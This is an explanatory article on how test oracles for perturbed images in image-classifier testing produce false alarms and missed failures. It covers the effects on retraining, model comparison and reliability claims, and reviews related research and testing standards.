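The original-label rule gives 135 wrong verdicts, although its total of 215 failures is close to the reference total of 230. Sixty of these are false alarms, in which the rule fails 20 correct new labels, 25 acceptable labels for ambiguous images and 15 correct error signals. The other 75 are missed failures, in which it passes 35 outdated labels on images that now show something else and 40 labels on images that show nothing recognisable. The totals are close because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

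The tester has to choose the reference. If "correct" means what was photographed, the original label is right for all 1,000 images, and 215 is the true number of failures. If the surrounding system can always handle an error signal safely, a tester might judge the labels by what the image shows but let every ⊥ pass, which gives 90 + 35 + 0 + 65 = 190 failures. Keeping the original label but accepting both labels for ambiguous images also gives 190, but only 115 images fail under both rules. The reference total also depends on the threshold for ambiguity. If the tester decided that too few viewers saw the second class, the 25 labels naming that class would become failures and the total would rise to 255.

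### What a single failure shows

A failing test supports a different conclusion under each rule:

| What failed | What the tester can conclude | What the tester must know first |
|---|---|---|
| The output changed when the image did | The classifier is unstable under this change | The output for the seed |
| The label differs from the judged label | The classifier gave a wrong label | What people see in the changed image |
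| The classifier gave a label where ⊥ was required | It should have declined and did not | That people cannot label the image |
| The output is outside the acceptable set | It differs by more than the tester allows | How the tester chose the limit |

In the invented run, the classifier's output changed for 215 images, so the tester can call the classifier unstable without knowing what the images show. The tester would need the judged labels to call those changes mistakes, and 60 of the changes were correct. Under the reference rule, the 230 failures are 125 wrong labels, 65 missing refusals and 40 error signals on images that people could label.

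Definitions of a failing test in the research literature often support only the conclusion that the classifier is unstable. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 studies, describes a test as failing when a classifier's outputs for the seed and the changed image differ although they should match. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats a failure as evidence that the network lacks robustness, which is a suitably modest claim.

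The *Concolic Testing* method compares the network's output for the new image with its output for the closest correctly labelled image. Under the similar rule from Sun and colleagues, the network passes if its output for the new image matches its output for any sufficiently close image. Suppose a new image clearly shows a 5 and is close to both a labelled 3 and a labelled 5, but slightly closer to the 3. A network that reads all three digits correctly passes under Sun and colleagues' rule but fails under the *Concolic Testing* rule.

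When a test fails because the output exceeds a numerical tolerance, the tester learns little about the harm the error would cause. If the limit is 12.5° and a network steers 15° away from the human label, the tester knows that the output broke the limit. Whether the car would have left the road depends on the road and the speed.

Testers also have to distinguish a wrong output from the fault that caused it. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, planted known faults in eight classifiers to see whether failing tests would reveal them. They trained one classifier to call a building a palace if the sky was clear and a castle if it was cloudy. For each classifier, they then generated 200 images that it got wrong and checked how often the feature tied to the planted fault had visibly changed.

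For the palace and castle classifier, the sky had changed in the expected way in 67% of the tests that started from a palace and 73% of those that started from a castle. The fault planted in another classifier was supposed to make it tell mugs from cups by the side the handle was on, but only about 15% of its failures showed this. Dunn and colleagues suggest that some of the classifiers had learned a different shortcut, or that the image generator was bad at making the relevant change. The researchers judged the images themselves, so the percentages are somewhat subjective. Still, a tester who saw only one or two failures of the mug classifier would probably not have found the fault.

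In earlier experiments with the same method, people judged that about 80% of the generated images had kept their label, which Dunn and colleagues consider high enough to reveal faults. That is reasonable for finding a pattern, since 160 correctly labeled images out of 200 can show one clearly, but a tester who reports the number of failures as a measure of quality needs a higher rate.

### Attackers and ordinary use

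The meaning of a failure also depends on where the image would come from. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that a system encounters by accident from those that an attacker makes on purpose. It also notes that security tests tend to use malicious inputs, while safety tests often look for harm that arises in ordinary use.

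A security test is meant to show whether an attacker could find an image that causes a harmful output. One genuine failure is enough to show this, so a single false alarm could reverse the conclusion, and it is worth having people check each reported failure. The number of failures matters less because it depends partly on how long the tester searched. Even if the search finds none, a better attack may succeed.

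In a reliability test, the tester wants to know how often the system will fail in use. The invented run has a failure rate of 23% by the reference rule, but that is the expected rate in use only if a camera produces the four kinds of image in the same proportions. The rate for each kind is 15% for images that kept their class, 67% for those with a new class, 8% for ambiguous ones and 81% for unrecognisable ones. Suppose that 97% of the camera's images keep their class, 2% are ambiguous, 1% are unrecognisable and none show a new class. The expected failure rate is then

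0.97 × 15% + 0.02 × 8.3% + 0.01 × 81.3% ≈ 15.5%

The original-label rule would give about 16% for the same camera. The choice of rule therefore matters little when nearly all images keep their label, as they may under mild weather or camera noise. It matters much more when a search program selects the images, because the search tends to collect images that have lost their label.

### Retraining on the failures

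Developers often use failing tests as new training data. Suppose they retrain the classifier on the 215 failures from the original-label rule, keeping the original labels. Those labels are right for 120 of the images, one of two acceptable answers for 30 ambiguous images, and wrong for the remaining 65, because those images show a new class or nothing recognisable.

This training would teach the classifier to give the original label to 35 images it had handled correctly, 20 by naming the new class and 15 by declining to label them. The training data would leave out the 75 missed failures, because the test had passed them.

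If the retraining succeeded completely, the classifier would return the original label for all 1,000 images, and failures on the test would fall from 215 to 0. Under the reference rule, failures would fall only from 230 to 140, and those on images with a new class or nothing recognisable would rise from 105 to 140.

Retraining without checking the images seems to be common. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists 19 studies that retrained a model on generated inputs, but it lists only 6 of them among the studies that checked by hand whether the inputs were still valid. It also lists 36 studies, including 14 of those 19, that counted generated inputs or the failures among them, and it lists 15 of the 36 as having manual checks. Not all of the studies used images. Even a manual check may have shown only that people could recognise an input, not that its original label still applied.

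Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, studied the effect of wrong labels in adversarial training, where each attacked image normally keeps its original label. They describe the true label as a set of probabilities, since an image can be partly ambiguous. Suppose an attack shifts 10% of the probability away from the original class in every image. If people then labelled the images in line with these probabilities, one in ten would get a different label. Keeping the original labels therefore makes about 10% of them wrong, even though every image still mostly resembles its original class.

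They also prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels for an idealised attack. For small changes, its main term is proportional to

ε(1 − q)

where ε is the size of the change and q is the average probability that the dataset's label is right for a clean image. The bound guarantees more wrong labels as the attack gets stronger or the original images get more ambiguous. If every clean image has one certain label, q is 1 and this term disappears.

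To look for this effect, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and trained an ordinary network on the altered images with their original labels. When the changes were relatively large, such as 16/255 per pixel value, the network's error on test images fell at first but rose again as training continued, which is a typical sign that a network has started to memorise wrong labels. The error did not rise again when the network was trained on unaltered photographs, or on photographs with random noise of up to 80/255.

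The experiment fits their explanation but does not prove it. Nobody asked people what the attacked photographs showed, and such attacks differ from random noise in other ways that could affect training.

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues replace the copied label with a set of probabilities. These combine the original label with the predictions of a network already trained to resist attacks. A calibration procedure sets the proportions automatically. They report consistent improvements across several models and datasets, but the new labels still come from a network, which can make mistakes. If there are only a few hundred failures, people can relabel the images directly. The developers can then train the classifier to return ⊥ for the unrecognisable images, or leave those images out.

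### Do the errors cancel when models are compared?

A tester might accept an imperfect rule because it applies to every model equally. If the aim is only to find the better model, the errors might cancel. For any rule,

reported failures = real failures + false alarms − missed failures

so a comparison is accurate only if false alarms minus missed failures comes to about the same number for both models.

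Using the same images does not guarantee this. Suppose a second invented classifier runs on the same 1,000 images and tends to keep the original label. In the order of the first table, its outputs are 700, 80 and 20 for images that kept their class; 55, 3 and 2 for those with a new class; 45, 12 and 3 for ambiguous ones; and 70, 8 and 2 for unrecognisable ones. As before, the other labels on new-class and ambiguous images are all acceptable.

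| Classifier | Reported under the original-label rule | False alarms | Missed failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 215 | 60 | 75 | 230 |
| Second | 130 | 17 | 125 | 238 |

The original-label rule makes the second classifier look much better than the first, although it is slightly worse by the reference rule. The original-label rule's errors would cancel if both classifiers responded the same way to images that had lost their label, and they would matter little if there were few such images.

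The defence is weaker still when a tool makes separate test images against each model, because the false alarms then depend on the images as well as on the model's answers. Suppose a tool finds 260 failures for model E and 250 for model F, but in 80 of E's failures and 40 of F's, the image no longer fits its original label and the model answered correctly. E then has 180 real failures and F has 210, so the ranking reverses. This is a realistic risk because attacks on more robust models are more likely to change what people see.

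Dunn and colleagues measured how much the choice of target matters. They made images that fooled one classifier, then showed them to two other networks that had been trained to resist small pixel changes. The table gives the share that these robust networks labelled correctly:

| Classifier the images were made to fool | Kind of change | First robust network | Second robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
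| EfficientNet-B4 | Small pixel changes | 56% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Made with an image generator | 27% | 24% |
| ResNet50 | Small pixel changes | 36% | 32% |
| ResNet50 | Made with an image generator | 25% | 22% |

The targeted classifier scores 0% on the images generated against it, because the tool kept only those that fooled it. When EfficientNet-B4 is the target, a robust network's 56-point lead over it is therefore weak evidence that the robust network is the better model. The robust network's score drops from 56% to 36% when the pixel changes target ResNet50 instead. Dunn and colleagues think this is probably because the robust networks share ResNet50's design.

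They conclude from the lower scores on generated images that these images reveal different faults than pixel changes do. Lost labels could explain part of the difference. If 20% of the generated images had lost their label, as in their earlier experiments, even a perfect classifier would score only 80% on them. That could account for the gaps of 10 and 11 points in the images made against ResNet50, but not for the whole 29-point gap in those made against EfficientNet-B4. The evidence for their conclusion is therefore stronger for EfficientNet-B4.

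A fairer comparison would pool equal numbers of images made against each model and run all the models on the whole pool. People would need to judge each image only once, since the label they choose does not depend on which model is being tested. The tester should report results separately for the images made against each model, so that readers can see how much a model's score depends on images designed to fool it.

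Ranking test-generation tools by the number of failures they find has a similar weakness. A tool can rank well by changing images in ways that make their original labels wrong, because every correct answer to a changed image then counts as a failure.

### Claims about safety

Sun and colleagues call matching perfect human perception on every input the "ultimate safety requirement" for a network. Passing their closeness test does not show that a network meets this requirement, so a safety claim based on such a test should cover only the system's stability under certain changes, not whether it recognised the images correctly.

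Missed failures are especially dangerous here, since they make a system look safer than it is. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give an example of a strict criterion for safety-critical systems, "99% reliability with 95% confidence", which requires 299 tests without a single failure. If a system failed 1% of the time, its chance of passing all 299 would be

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

or just under 5%. The calculation assumes that every verdict is right.

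Suppose the tester draws the 299 images from a source like the invented run and requires the original label. A flawless classifier would name the new class for 6% of the images and return ⊥ for another 8%, so it would fail at least 14% of the tests and almost certainly would not pass all 299. A classifier that always kept the original label would pass every test, even though it would be wrong on 14% of the images under the reference rule.

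Having people check the reported failures removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the rule missed. In the invented run, the original-label rule detected 155 of the 230 real failures, or 67%. If it detected the same share for another system, 299 passes in a row would support a claim of only about 98.5% reliability, and the tester would need 444 to support 99%.

Reported margins of error do not cover these mistakes either. If the tester accepts the original label or ⊥, the pass rate in the invented run is 84%, with a margin of about 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The pass rate by the reference rule is 77%, far outside that range. More tests would narrow the margin but would not bring the measured pass rate closer to 77%.

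### What testing standards say about expected results

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) define an adversarial example as an input made by slightly changing one that works, so that the model gives an incorrect result with high confidence. The definition does not specify whether the result must be incorrect for the original image or for the changed one.

A newer specification, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), explains how to apply the general software testing standards to AI. It has testers choose tests based on the risks of the particular system. This would let a tester justify different rules for different uses, such as requiring ⊥ where a confident mistake could injure someone. It also covers test documentation, which is a sensible place to record the chosen rule and the reason for it.

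The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard for computer vision, *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), which divides evaluation methods by task. For tasks such as object detection, the tester compares the output with a well-defined reference. For tasks such as describing a picture or answering questions about it, the draft notes that several outputs may be acceptable. But a particular image, such as a blurred digit, can also be ambiguous in a task that normally has one right answer.

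The draft also says that datasets should have consistent and validated labels, and that accuracy figures alone cannot guarantee stable performance in every setting. Both points apply to perturbed images, since a label validated for the seed may no longer fit the test image. The draft has been out for comment since March 2026 and could still change. CEN links it to the EU AI Act and plans to publish the standard in March 2027.

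The ISTQB syllabus is training material, not a standard, but it gives testers more direct advice. When the expected result is unclear, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggest agreeing on tolerances, consulting experts, checking metamorphic relations or using another model as a substitute oracle. They warn that experts can disagree, that a wrong metamorphic relation can give "false confidence", and that a second model may repeat the first one's errors.

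The last warning has some support from practice. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) examines a method that runs several networks on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. The method passed some wrong outputs because all the networks made the same mistake, and it flagged some inputs that the tested network had handled correctly.

The syllabus gives less careful guidance on adversarial tests. It describes them as slight, often imperceptible changes that cause incorrect predictions, but its section on them does not tell testers to check whether the correct label has changed. Testers could fill much of this gap by applying the syllabus's advice on training data to perturbed images before deciding which outputs should fail. It recommends that several people label each item independently, that testers measure how well they agree, and that ambiguous or safety-critical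 items get priority.
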